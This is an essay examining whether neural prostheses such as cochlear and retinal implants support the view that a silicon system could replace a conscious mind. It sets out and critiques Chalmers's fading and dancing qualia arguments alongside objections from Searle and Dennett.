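# Whether neural prostheses show that a mind could be replaced by a silicon computer

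## What a neural prosthesis is and what its success is said to show

A neural prosthesis is a device that exchanges signals with the nervous system to restore or replace one of its functions. Cochlear implants give deaf people a form of hearing, retinal implants give some blind people a form of sight, and experimental implants turn the brain activity of paralysed people into text or the movements of a robotic arm. Some philosophers and engineers see these devices as the first steps towards a silicon brain. They reason that if silicon can take over one part of the nervous system, it could in time take over the rest, and there would still be a mind. Since no one has built a silicon brain, their argument depends on the inference from the existing devices to a complete replacement.

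The cochlear implant is a neural prosthesis for hearing. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, a processor selects and arranges it, and electrodes send the result as electric pulses to different regions of the auditory nerve. According to the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, the implant bypasses the damaged parts of the ear, whereas a hearing aid only makes sounds louder. By December 2019, surgeons had implanted about 736,900 registered devices worldwide.

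One recipient was a girl who heard normally with both ears until she was five, when the hearing in one ear began to fail. She received an implant in that ear at ten. About three years later, researchers asked her to compare the sound of the implant with what she heard in her good ear, which most implant users cannot do. Dorman, Natale and Stohl (2026) describe the test in *Ten years of research on the sound quality of cochlear implants*. The researchers played clean speech to the implant and altered speech to her good ear, adjusting the altered version until she said the two sounded alike. Her match kept only the frequencies between 0.4 and 1.0 kilohertz and added a slow, swirling distortion. She said the implant sounded like someone talking from behind a door, or with a hand over their mouth. Yet she used the implant very well. *Cross-Modal Re-Organization in Clinical Populations with Hearing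 Loss*, a review that appears to cover the same child, reports excellent speech perception and a good ability to tell where sounds came from.

Her case shows that electronics can send a living brain signals good enough for a person to hear and understand speech. It does not show that electronics can hear, because everything from the auditory nerve inwards was still her own tissue, and the hearing may all have happened there.

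### Four kinds of device

The term "neuroprosthesis" covers machines with little in common. Gupta, Vardalakis and Wagner (2023), in *Neuroprosthetics*, trace the term to a 1971 publication on a spinal implant for emptying the bladder after paraplegia, and describe the field's aim as "replacing or modulating" parts of the nervous system. A device's relevance to whether silicon could replace a mind depends greatly on whether it replaces or modulates, and on where in the nervous system it does so.

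Some devices, such as the cochlear implant and the PRIMA retinal implant, supply input. PRIMA is a silicon chip two millimetres square that surgeons place under the retina of people whose light-sensing cells have died. Camera glasses project a near-infrared image onto the chip, and its 378 pixels turn that light into electrical pulses that stimulate the next layer of living retinal cells. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26 of the 32 recipients tested after a year had improved by the equivalent of ten letters or more on an eye chart.

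Other devices read the brain's output. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews one speech interface in which electrodes in the motor cortex record neurons firing while a paralysed person tries to speak. Software turns the recording into text at 62 words a minute, and with a vocabulary of 125,000 words it got roughly one word in four wrong. The device does the job of the mouth and the nerves that lead to it. The person still decides what to say, and as far as anyone knows does so with neurons.

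Deep brain stimulation, by contrast, changes the activity of an existing brain circuit. In its conventional form for Parkinson's disease, an electrode delivers 100 to 185 pulses a second to a structure deep in the brain, which eases tremor, stiffness and slowness of movement. The circuit continues to do its own work, and the stimulator does not take over any computation from the cells that the disease has killed.

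Finally, a few experimental devices replace a circuit between two living regions. The leading example is a memory prosthesis for the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. It records from one region of the hippocampus, predicts how a second region would normally respond, and stimulates the second region in that pattern. A related device records from the motor cortex and stimulates the spinal cord below an injury, so that a paralysed person can walk. This device mainly replaces a line of communication, whereas the memory device has to compute the signals that the missing tissue would have sent.

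Only a device of this last kind resembles a replaced piece of brain. A typical neuron receives signals from some neurons and sends signals to others, so a substitute needs living tissue on both sides and must correctly convert incoming signals into outgoing ones. A replacement device is a prosthesis that takes over the input-output work of a piece of neural tissue, rather than only stimulating or recording. PRIMA is one, since it does the work of lost light-sensing cells, but it works at the edge of the nervous system, where the input is light. Most of the successes are at that edge. *Neuromorphic-Based Neuroprostheses for Brain Rewiring* notes that the great majority of neuroprostheses aim to restore sensation or movement, and that researchers have tried to restore cognitive abilities in only a few cases.

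### What "mind" means in the argument

People who argue about replacing the mind may mean any of three things, and the case of the girl with the implant already shows that two of them are distinct.

One is cognitive performance, meaning what a person can recognise, remember, work out and say. Psychologists can test it, and a device can improve or worsen it. Gupta and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,622 patients in which deep brain stimulation at one common target worsened memory and verbal fluency, although it helps with movement.

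Another is experience, or what it is like for someone to see, hear or feel. Philosophers also call it phenomenal consciousness, and they call its felt qualities, such as the look of red or the muffled sound of a voice behind a door, qualia. The girl's performance was excellent but her experience was odd, which a speech test alone would not have revealed. Electrical hearing has a frequency resolution on the order of ten times poorer than normal, according to Dorman and colleagues. Her implant therefore sent her brain a different signal, so it is unsurprising that she heard something different, and her case is not an example of identical function with different experience.

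A further question is whether the same person would survive the replacement. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, considers a copying procedure that leaves the original brain unharmed. If it worked perfectly, the original and the copy might both be conscious and remember the same childhood, but there would be two of them, and it is hard to see how both could be the one person who went in for the procedure. So somebody could accept that a silicon brain would have experiences and still deny that the patient had survived the change. The contested question is whether it would have experiences, because performance can be measured, and the question of survival hardly arises unless there is someone at the end who might be the patient.

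### Three conclusions of rising strength

PRIMA and the cochlear implant show that a silicon part can serve a living brain. This is the most modest conclusion drawn from such devices, and nobody in the debate needs to deny it.

A much stronger claim is that an all-silicon functional isomorph of a brain would be conscious. The definitions come from the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. To give a system's functional organization, one specifies

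- a number of components;
- the possible states of each component;
- the rules by which each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and by which the outputs depend on those states.

This organization does not depend on what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share it and are in corresponding states at the time. Chalmers adds the condition about states because otherwise a sleeping twin might count as his isomorph without having the same experiences.

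Any physical system has many functional organizations, depending on the grain, or how finely one divides it into parts and states. At a very coarse grain, a brain has two parts, the left and right hemispheres, and many things unlike a brain could share that simple organization. Chalmers therefore requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably enough. His principle of organizational invariance holds that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system, at that grain, has the same experiences. He means this as a claim about the laws of the actual world, and he defends it with thought experiments in which chips gradually replace neurons. The broader idea that a mind needs the right organization but no particular material is called substrate independence.

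A still stronger claim is that a program on an ordinary computer would be conscious if it simulated a brain accurately enough. Computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience, leads to this claim. A silicon isomorph has a physical part for every neuron, and those parts act on one another as the neurons did. An ordinary computer instead stores numbers that represent the neurons and updates those numbers by following instructions. It is disputed whether the computer has the brain's causal organization or only a description of it. Özkural compares simulating a brain on a computer to transferring a 35mm film to a digital format, which keeps the information but completely changes the medium. He expects a brain simulation to have some experience, with a different "texture" from ours. But he expects it to have any experience at all because he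 relies on the hypothesis that every physical system has experience of some sort, and readers who reject that hypothesis have little reason to accept his conclusion.

### Causing an experience and being part of it

Something that an experience depends on may contribute to it causally or be part of what constitutes it. Suppose that someone is looking at a red book by the light of a lamp. The lamp makes a causal contribution, affecting the experience from outside without being part of it. Some of the activity in the person's brain is presumably part of what seeing red physically consists in, a relation called constitution. Switching off either the lamp or that brain activity would make the experience of red go away, so the fact that an experience depends on something does not show which of the two relations holds. Similarly, as Özkural remarks, we do not take a computer's power supply to be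 part of the computation, although the computation stops without it.

### The inference, and where it can fail

Some authors reason from real prostheses to artificial minds. *Brain Prostheses as a Dynamic System (Immortalizing the Human Brain?)* (2007) starts from attempts to link brains to electronics and suggests that artificial tissue of any material could restore what a damaged brain has lost, provided that it matches the causal complexity of the original. Sunday Grève and Yu give a fuller version of the argument in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2023). They begin with prosthetic limbs that exchange signals with the brain, so that some amputees feel where the artificial limb is. They then imagine Thesea, a patient with a degenerative disease, whose surgeons replace her nervous system bit by bit over many years and give her time to adapt after each operation. They think Thesea would eventually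 be a conscious machine.

Put generally, the inference runs:

1. A device does the work of some part of the nervous system.
2. The person's mind seems unchanged.
3. So the device realizes that part of the mind; that is, the device is now what that part of the mind physically consists in.
4. So devices could replace all the parts, and the mind would remain.

A related argument is purely hypothetical. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as a common challenge to non-physicalist theories of mind. In it, a functionally identical chip replaces one neuron, the change is held to be too small to alter consciousness, and the step is repeated until no neurons remain. The argument stipulates that the chips are functionally identical. Anyone who argues from actual prostheses has evidence instead, but cannot make the same assumption, because no existing device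 is functionally identical to what it replaced.

That is the first place where the inference can fail, because whether a device "does the work" of a part depends on how finely the work is specified. The girl's implant delivered intelligible speech but fell well short of delivering everything an ear does, so whether it did the work of an ear depends on which of these is the work. The living brain also compensates for some of the device's shortcomings. Dorman and colleagues describe a patient whose deepest electrode carried sound centred on 291 hertz to nerve cells that normally serve about 1,357 hertz. Voices should have sounded far too high, but the researchers had to raise the pitch by only 15 hertz to match what the patient heard. They conclude that the patient's hearing had somehow compensated for the mismatch. Thesea's surgeons rely on this kind of adaptation. As the operations go on,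 less and less living tissue is left to adapt, so the later implants would have to do the adapting themselves.

The claim that the mind "seems unchanged" is open to question, because a patient can perform well and be content even when the experience is quite different from what it was. Another of the patients, after three years with an implant, described its sound as clear, rich and normal. But the sound that this patient rated 9.8 out of 10 as a match for the implant's had a raised pitch, flattened intonation, heavy blurring and a metallic ring.

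Even if nothing has changed, that doesn't show that the device realizes part of the mind. It might only help cause experience, as a lamp does. Sunday Grève and Yu argue that a prosthetic limb can be "partly constitutive" of consciousness because the nervous system constitutes consciousness and now extends into the limb. But they take the first premise to mean that some nervous activity underlies everything that happens in the mind. That could be true of the nervous system as a whole even if not every nerve in the arm helps constitute experience. Amputees who feel a phantom hand have an experience that seems to be located in the hand after the hand and its nerves are gone, which suggests that the nerves of a limb may only ever have been causes of such experience.

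The last step goes from replacing some parts to replacing all of them. A four-legged table may stay up with any one leg removed, but not with all four removed. Sunday Grève and Yu concede that the case of the limb does not establish that machines can be conscious, since some human part may be necessary. They reply that peripheral and central nerves are fundamentally the same kind of thing, and that an objector ought to say where the replacement would go wrong. That is a fair request, but it is not enough to support the argument, because not knowing where a process would fail is a poor reason to think it would succeed, particularly when all the available successes come from the periphery. They also decline to restrict "machine" to digital computers. So if Thesea did come through every operation with her experiences intact, her case would show that a brain can be made of something other than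 neurons, but the claim that a program could have experiences would still need a separate argument.

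## The case that a working replacement shows the mind does not need neurons

Functionalists about consciousness think that a system has experiences because of the way its parts affect one another, regardless of what the parts are. Their best-known argument is a thought experiment about what would happen to a person if surgeons replaced her neurons with chips a few at a time. The idea came from a debate about computers rather than from work on implants.

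In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle denied that running the right program could by itself make a machine understand anything. He thought brains understand because they have causal powers that a program does not supply. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in *The ‘causal power’ of machines* (1980), where he imagined chips replacing brain cells one at a time. If each chip does for its neighbours what the cell used to do, the person should go on talking just as before. Anyone who sides with Searle then has to say when the person's words stopped meaning anything, even though the person's behaviour would not change at that point.

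Steven Savitt, in *Searle's demon and the brain simulator reply* (1982), and Tom Cuda, in *Against neural chauvinism* (1985), discussed similar replacements. Chalmers lists them, along with Pylyshyn and Searle himself, among those who discussed such cases before him. Cuda's title sums up the functionalists' complaint that insisting that a mind needs neurons looks like favouritism towards the material our brains happen to be made of.

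Özkural reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec held that conscious experience would not change at all as electronic neurons replaced biological ones. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued for much the same view. He said that a functionally equivalent simulation of a brain would talk about consciousness as fluently as we do and would claim to have it, and he asked why we should think it was lying.

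A machine that says it is in pain could be wrong without lying. It might have no experiences, and so contain nobody who could lie, or it might have experiences and be sincerely mistaken about them. Özkural finds Minsky's argument quite convincing but still sees a gap in it. Experience might accompany the brain's electrical signals while being physically distinct from them, so a device could reproduce the signals without the experience. To close the gap, a functionalist needs a reason to think that a system that works exactly like a conscious person can't be wrong about being conscious. Chalmers tries to give one, while other functionalists prefer to start from devices that already exist.

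### Reasoning from devices that exist

Sunday Grève and Yu point out that we don't know what consciousness fundamentally is, so we have no idea how to build it from scratch. They avoid this problem by starting with somebody who is already conscious and changing what she is made of. Their one condition is that the engineering must not be mainly biological. That excludes having children, as well as stem cell therapy and similar ways of growing new nerve cells, because we would naturally call the result a human being and not a machine.

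Their argument about prosthetic limbs, which came up earlier in outline, has three premises:

1. The nervous system constitutes human consciousness, in the sense that nervous activity underlies whatever happens in the mind.
2. People's conscious states normally include sensations from their limbs, because the nervous system extends into the limbs.
3. Some amputees' conscious states include sensations based in a prosthetic limb, because engineers have artificially restored the relevant parts of the nervous system.

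Some proponents conclude that an amputee's nervous system extends into the prosthesis, and that a machine is therefore part of what constitutes the amputee's consciousness.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. The evidence for this premise is that some prosthetic limbs exchange signals with the brain in both directions, which gives their users fine control and a sense of where the limb is, and also reduces phantom sensations. This evidence concerns only what the amputee can do and feel. The word "because" in the premise adds the claim that the electronics count as restored nervous system, not merely as a good source of signals for the nervous system that remains. Someone who thinks a prosthesis contributes to experience only as a lamp contributes to seeing will reject that claim, and therefore the premise, however good the limbs become.

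After the limb example, Sunday Grève and Yu turn to Thesea, an imagined patient whose entire nervous system is replaced over many years. They expect research on neural interfaces and new electronic components to make more and more of the system replaceable. They accept that people will disagree about how much of Thesea must be replaced before she counts as a machine, but think this doesn't matter because the principle is the same at every stage. They also accept that the process might fail at some point, and think finding that point would be of great scientific interest. Until someone finds it, they say, we are "reasonably justified" in believing that a human could slowly become a machine and stay conscious. Their argument places the burden of proof on those who doubt this, and it is only as strong as the trend it extrapolates from, which so far consists of devices at the edge of the nervous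 system.

Randal Koene, a neuroengineer, has a more direct plan, which he calls whole brain emulation. He wants to copy a brain so exactly that the copy reproduces every phenomenon of the mind, and then run it on a chip or a supercomputer. A 2012 profile in the East Bay Express describes his start-up's designs for wireless probes small enough to travel in the bloodstream, which would record neural activity in great detail from thousands or millions of places at once. Koene does not think he has to understand the mind to copy it. He argues that a person can copy software "line by line" without knowing the strategy behind it, and he compares himself to a bricklayer who couldn't design a bridge but could reproduce one brick by brick.

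The profile presents the hippocampal memory prosthesis as a sign that such a replacement may be closer than sceptics suppose. In the experiment, researchers chemically cut the link between two parts of a rat's hippocampus and put a chip in its place. The rats formed lasting memories of what they had learned only when the chip was on. The optimism is mostly the reporter's. Koene called the work impressive but denied that the chip stores meaningful memories. His own confidence rests on the assumption that a copy with the right connections will be conscious. Restoring a rat's memory with a chip can't show that this is true. The assumption needs a principle linking experience to organization, and Chalmers tried to defend one in his 1995 paper.

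### Organizational invariance, exactly

The principle of organizational invariance holds that any functional isomorph of a conscious system, at the fine grain described earlier, has qualitatively identical experiences, meaning that they feel the same in every respect. The principle does not imply that the original and the isomorph are the same person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives the example of a molecule-for-molecule twin, who would share his organization and his kind of experience. If somebody killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not keep him alive.

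The principle could be false in two ways. An isomorph might have no experience, which philosophers call absent qualia. Or it might have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original sees red, which they call inverted qualia.

Before 1995 the arguments on this subject rested largely on intuition. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to reproduce the functional organization of a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Searle made a similar point with water pipes. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to see why 10<sup>11</sup> neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. Intuition is therefore a poor guide, and since experiments on consciousness are so difficult, the two sides seem stuck. He argues that anyone who denies the principle must accept something much less plausible about people who are only partly silicon. He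 gives one argument against absent qualia and another that also covers inverted qualia.

### Fading qualia

Suppose that absent qualia are possible. Then there could be a silicon isomorph of Chalmers with no experiences, which he calls Robot. He constructs a series of intermediate cases between himself and Robot.

In the first case, a single chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny transducers turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes on them, and effectors turn the result back into electrical and chemical signals for the neighbouring neurons. In the second case, a chip also replaces an adjacent neuron, and the two chips communicate digitally, so they need no converters between them. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry remains only around its border, and in the final case there is none. If glial cells, the brain's non-neural cells, turn out to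 matter to the organization, chips replace them too. Throughout, the system controls a body, receives input from it, and behaves exactly as Chalmers would.

He imagines the whole series at a basketball game. He sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd, smells junk food and perhaps has a throbbing headache. Robot behaves the same way but feels nothing. Somewhere in the series between him and Robot, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.

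If experience vanishes at one step, then a single neuron makes the difference between full consciousness and none. Switching that neuron for its chip and back would turn all experience off and on again. Chalmers thinks this would require a sharp break in the laws of nature unlike any that we know of. He points out that even physical systems that react violently to small changes depend on those changes continuously, with intermediate values, so they are models of fading. In the later essay, he adds a regress. If replacing one component extinguishes experience, that component can be divided into ten parts, which are then replaced one at a time. Either experience fades across these replacements, or one part is decisive and can be divided again. Eventually the opponent must either accept fading or say that replacing a minute fragment of a cell eliminates consciousness entirely.

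If experience fades along the way from neurons to silicon, then Joe, who is about halfway along, is still conscious, but his experience is much degraded. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink, and shades that look different to Chalmers look the same to him. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels his headache as the mildest twinge. Yet Joe has the same functional organization as Chalmers, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise and his headache. If judgment depends on how one's cognitive system works, then Joe also *judges* that his experiences are vivid, which makes him wrong about nearly everything he feels, with no way of finding out.

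Chalmers thinks we should refuse to accept that result. Robot's error is less troubling, because if Robot has no experience then in a sense there is nobody there to be wrong. Joe, however, is conscious, rational and attentive, and he reasons as well as Chalmers does. Chalmers says that in all the cases we know of, people like that can generally judge their experience accurately. This holds even when experience fades in ordinary ways. When we get drowsy, our experience and our functioning dim together, and we don't go on believing that we are wide awake. A dog presumably has a poorer experience of colour than we do, and its visual system also discriminates fewer colours. Joe's visual system, by contrast, still distinguishes all the wavelengths it ever did.

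Speaks's (2018) lecture handout *Fading qualia and dancing qualia* reduces the argument to two premises: if absent qualia are empirically possible, so are fading qualia, and fading qualia are not empirically possible. Together they imply that absent qualia are not empirically possible either. An opponent who rejects the first premise has to accept that qualia could disappear suddenly, and one who rejects the second has to accept that someone like Joe could exist, whose qualia fade without his noticing.

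Chalmers allows that experience might dwindle to nothing by small degrees. He objects to what the people in the middle would be like, and he would raise the same objection if he considered only one of them, Joe. His argument may resemble the puzzle of the heap, in which one takes away a grain of sand at a time and "proves" that a single grain is a heap, but it does not rely on that puzzle's assumption that one small step never makes a difference.

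The argument therefore depends on how implausible it is that a rational person could be wrong about his own experience in this way. People with certain brain injuries insist that they can see when they are blind, but Chalmers replies that their belief-forming mechanisms are damaged, while Joe's work normally. Searle suggests that the patient might know perfectly well that he was going blind while his mouth kept reporting red objects. Chalmers answers that nothing in Joe could hold this knowledge, because his remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he was thinking about basketball, and nobody supposes that the chips are thinking about going blind.

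Whether Joe is in good working order is harder to settle. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's objection that, on a natural reading, Joe does have a pathology, since the processes he uses to introspect are misfiring completely. Chalmers says that Joe functions as well as Chalmers himself does because the two are isomorphic. Block replies that this begs the question by assuming that anything with the same organization is in equally good order. The objection seems right but limited. Mogensen agrees that the assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, though he also thinks that something bizarre is going on with Joe and that somebody may well repair the argument. He resists the argument by saying that Joe is not definitely having faint experiences, because it is indeterminate whether he is having any experiences at all.

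Everyone whose introspection we have had reason to trust has had a brain made of neurons. Healthy people are usually right about whether a colour looks bright to them, but we can't tell from their cases whether this is due to the organization of their brains or the material, since that organization has only ever occurred in neurons. Chalmers can reply that it would be strange for the material to matter when all the mechanisms of judgment work without regard to it. This argument has some force, but it depends on how much strangeness we expect from consciousness, and people differ on that.

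### Dancing qualia

Even if the argument about Joe succeeds, it shows only that an isomorph has experiences of some sort, which might be quite different from ours. One cannot simply repeat the argument to rule out inverted qualia. Suppose that the experience of red gradually shifts towards blue as chips replace neurons. People in the middle of the series experience intermediate colours, as vivid as before and with as many shades. Unlike Joe, they are right when they say that they are having an intense experience or that two shades look different.

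So Chalmers compares two neighbours in the series. He supposes that the original sees red and the full silicon isomorph sees blue, and considers the systems with 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent of the brain replaced. If every step were too small for a single person to notice, ten such steps could not add up to a difference as large as that between red and blue. At least one pair of neighbours must therefore have noticeably different experiences while differing in no more than a tenth of their make-up. For simplicity, Chalmers takes himself as the first of the pair and supposes that the second, Bill, sees blue. Bill has silicon in one small region where Chalmers has neurons.

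The surgeons now build a silicon circuit just like Bill's and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup. Transducers and effectors connect it to the rest of the brain, and a switch determines whether the neural circuit or the silicon one is in control. Both circuits can receive the brain's signals all the time, which keeps the backup in the right state, but only the one in control sends signals out. While the neurons are in control, the backup has no effect on the processing, and Chalmers goes on seeing a red apple on his desk.

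When someone flips the switch, Chalmers becomes the same kind of system as Bill, apart from a disconnected bit of neural tissue that the surgeons could destroy if anyone worried about it. Since Bill sees the apple as blue, Chalmers now does too. Flipping the switch back makes the apple look red again, and flipping it repeatedly makes his experience alternate between the two colours.

He notices nothing, because the silicon circuit sends the rest of his brain exactly what the neural circuit would have sent. He is not startled or distracted, and he has no inclination to say that something odd is happening, even if he is staring at the apple with his full attention. Chalmers finds this harder to believe than Joe's predicament, because the change is large and immediate and happens to someone who was seeing red a moment ago. He argues that if this could happen, we would also have no right to assume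 that it isn't already happening to us, since the atoms and molecules in our neurons are constantly being exchanged and rearranged while the neurons keep functioning. We trust that the colours we see stay the same because we think we would notice if they changed, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia can no longer rely on that reason.

The same argument works against absent qualia. Somewhere in the series between a person with vivid experience and a robot with none, there must be two neighbouring systems whose experiences differ significantly. Switching between their circuits would make the subject's experience go from vivid to tepid and back without the subject noticing.

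Chalmers admits to some loopholes:

- **Small inversions.** Ten unnoticeable steps might lead from a dark red to a slightly darker one, so the argument leaves very mild differences open.
- **The size of the circuit.** If the switch controlled half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. Chalmers thinks a fifth or a quarter might be safe. He also notes that colour experience may depend on a small part of the visual cortex, and then one small circuit could make the whole change from red to blue at once.
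- **Speed.** A much faster or slower isomorph couldn't exchange parts with a living brain, so one would have to run the test on a version adjusted to match.
- **History.** If the character of experience depended on where someone was born, for instance, a switch could not vary it.
- **Attention.** An inversion at the unattended edge of vision might go unnoticed.

He thinks none of these is an attractive position for an opponent. It would be odd if colours could be inverted only when nobody was attending to them, or only by an amount too small to matter.

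### The switch as a prosthesis experiment

The backup circuit in Chalmers's thought experiment is a replacement device and, like the hippocampal prosthesis, has living tissue on both sides. Chalmers says the experiment could be done in principle, though the practical difficulties would be immense. His switch alternates between a working chip and the working tissue it copies, and behaviour stays the same. In the rat experiment, behaviour changed with the switch because the comparison was between a working chip and a broken connection.

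The girl who compared her cochlear implant with her good ear is perhaps the closest thing to a human subject for such a test, but the implant sent her brain a much poorer signal than the ear did. To reproduce Chalmers's thought experiment, engineers would have to improve the implant until the brain received exactly the signal a healthy ear would send, and then set up the same comparison between implant and natural tissue in the parts of the brain on which the experience of sound depends.

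Chalmers is so sure what the subject would say that he sees no point in doing the experiment. He expects the subject to report that the apple had stayed the same shade of red and that he had noticed nothing unusual, and to come out more convinced than ever that organization determines qualia. Chalmers concedes that this would not be a proof, but thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously.

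That last remark overstates what the experiment can show. The set-up guarantees that a subject with this organization would give the same report even if his experience had changed, so the report alone can't favour either side. If anything supports Chalmers's side, it is the premise that a rational person who is paying attention would notice a change from red to blue, and Chalmers has that premise before any surgery takes place.

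### What the argument claims, and on what condition

Chalmers argues that absent and inverted qualia are naturally impossible, that is, ruled out by the actual laws of nature. He grants that they are at least intelligible, but observes that a universe without relativity is also intelligible, and that this does not refute Einstein. He offers his thought experiments as a plausibility argument, not a proof, so an opponent can still reject the conclusion by accepting that an implausible case like Joe or the dancing colours could occur.

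He defends what he calls nonreductive functionalism, the view that the right functional organization is enough for experience as a matter of natural law. This does not mean that experience is nothing more than functional organization. A dualist who thinks experience is something over and above the physical could accept the view, as long as they also accept that the laws connecting the two do not depend on what the system is made of.

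The argument also depends on an isomorph existing. If neurons do something that no chip can do, there are no silicon isomorphs, and the principle of organizational invariance implies nothing about silicon. Chalmers says so, and Mogensen stresses that one can accept the principle while holding that only systems made of neurons and similar cells could have a brain's organization. So the principle could be true and Thesea could still lose her mind when chips replace her neurons.

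If isomorphs are possible, the conclusion applies to much more than silicon. One could replace neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another, then have each person take over the work of several others, keeping written records, until a single worker runs the whole system with marks on paper. Chalmers accepts that if the causal organization survives these changes, the system has experiences, although the worker does not share them. Readers who find that incredible may treat it as a reason to re-examine the case of Joe.

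Chalmers applies the same reasoning to computer simulation. A standard objection, which the linguist George Lakoff puts to Koene in the East Bay Express, is that nobody gets wet from a computer model of the weather. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, because wetness depends on more than organization. But he argues that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organization. If the earlier arguments have shown that consciousness also depends only on organization, a good enough simulation of a brain will be conscious. This reply is fair, but it adds no new support, and it assumes that the simulating machine has the brain's causal organization, which is disputed.

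In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was more convincing than the fading qualia argument, even as an argument against absent qualia. According to Mogensen, he now considers the fading argument stronger. In *Mind Uploading* he discusses the fading argument in some detail and mentions the dancing argument only briefly, as a reason to think an upload would have the same experiences as the original.

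### What a count of implants cannot supply

Surgeons have fitted hundreds of thousands of cochlear implants, but more devices like today's would not be enough to show that a silicon mind is possible. Every existing device changes the function of the system as well as its material, usually for the worse, and leaves most of the brain as it was. If a patient's experience changes, the altered signal may be the reason, and if it stays the same, the remaining neurons may be responsible. In Chalmers's thought experiments, the organization stays fixed and only the material varies, so any change in experience would have to be due to the material.

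Sunday Grève and Yu ask their critics to say where Thesea's operations would go wrong. Chalmers's thought experiments improve on this demand by supplying an argument that covers every place they might. If experience disappears anywhere along his series, either a trivial change destroys it all at once or some rational person is hopelessly wrong about his own mind. This bears on the comparison with a table, which can lose any one leg but not all four. A table with no legs visibly falls, but nothing visible goes wrong in Chalmers's series, because each step preserves the organization by stipulation. The opponent therefore has to suppose that experience collapses while everything that normally accompanies it remains.

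Chalmers mentions prosthetic arms and legs, and the prospect of prosthetic eyes, when he answers the complaint that replacing neurons is science fiction. They help to show that a prosthetic neuron is not impossible in principle. He does not count them as evidence that silicon is conscious, and his argument does not require them to be.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally, few will seriously believe that these friends and relatives aren't conscious, and that gradually extending the replacement to full uploading will persuade most of the remaining doubters. He is probably right about how people would react, but the friends and relatives would behave normally even if their experience had faded, so general agreement that they were conscious would not be further evidence that their experience was intact.

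## The case that experience needs living tissue even if function is preserved

Some opponents of functionalism accept Chalmers's assumptions that each chip implanted in the surgery does exactly what its neuron did and that the patient behaves normally to the end. But they think experience depends on living material as well as on how that material is organized, so it is lost when the tissue is replaced. They then have to say what happens to a patient whose brain is half tissue and half silicon, and they disagree sharply about it.

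### Searle and the causal powers of the brain

The view has its roots in Searle's 1980 paper. He imagined a man following a program to operate a large set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When the man receives a question in Chinese, he opens the valves specified in the program, and a sensible answer in Chinese comes out. The man understands no Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that he and the pipes together understand it. The pipes copy the brain's pattern of firing, but Searle held that they lack its causal power to produce understanding.

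Searle allowed that things other than neurons might have this power. He thought that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that Martians might think with brains of a quite different chemistry. He considered this a question for experiment, like whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll. So a chip might have the right powers, but copying a neuron's inputs and outputs does not guarantee that it has them. Searle left it to science to discover what these powers are, so nobody can yet inspect a chip for them.

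In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle presents a thought experiment about gradually replacing a brain with silicon. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes it at length in his review of the book (1993) because he thinks Searle's case rests on it. In it, your brain is deteriorating and you are slowly going blind. Doctors put silicon chips into your visual cortex, and your sight returns. The deterioration continues and the doctors add more chips, until your whole brain is silicon. Searle asks you to imagine from the inside what this would be like and describes three possible outcomes.

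In the happiest outcome, your thoughts, experiences and memories carry on as before. Searle allowed that this was logically possible but, according to Dennett, found it empirically absurd. In another, your mental life continues but you gradually lose the ability to act on it, and the doctors give you up for dead while you are still conscious. In the outcome philosophers discuss most, your experience gradually shrinks to nothing while your body carries on normally, so nobody else can tell. As it shrinks, the doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice, which you no longer control, saying that you see a red object.

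Searle concluded that in this last case the chips had duplicated some of the brain's input-output functions but not its power to produce conscious states. Dennett replies that the story doesn't show this. The voice may belong to a new consciousness, produced by the chips, that is taking over your body, with your name, memories and skills, while you die. This possibility is easy to overlook because Searle tells us to imagine everything from the inside, which directs attention to the person who is dying. Dennett adds that Searle leaves us no way to find out which has happened, since neither studying the brain and chips nor the dying patient's own point of view could settle it.

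This seems a fair criticism of Searle's conclusion from the story. The story describes chips that lack the power to produce consciousness, and perhaps shows that we can imagine such chips, but it gives no reason to think that real chips would lack that power.

### Whether there is room for the patient's horror

Chalmers objects to the story itself. He sets the paralysed patient aside because chips that cause paralysis have changed the brain's functional organization, and his principle covers only systems that preserve that organization. The patient who can't control his voice is supposed to have preserved it, yet he has acquired a new belief (that he can't see), a new desire (to cry out) and a new emotion (amazement).

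Chalmers argues that if a patient with silicon chips in his brain felt horror that never affected his behaviour, the horror would still have to show up in some process inside him, unless we accept a very strong form of dualism. The remaining neurons work just as before, and nobody attributes the horror to the chips, so it could only show up in an interaction between the two that makes no difference to any of the processing. Chalmers thinks the laws linking minds to brains would then be absurdly arbitrary, because the same organization would produce delight at the pretty colours when it occurred in neurons but despair when part of it occurred in silicon.

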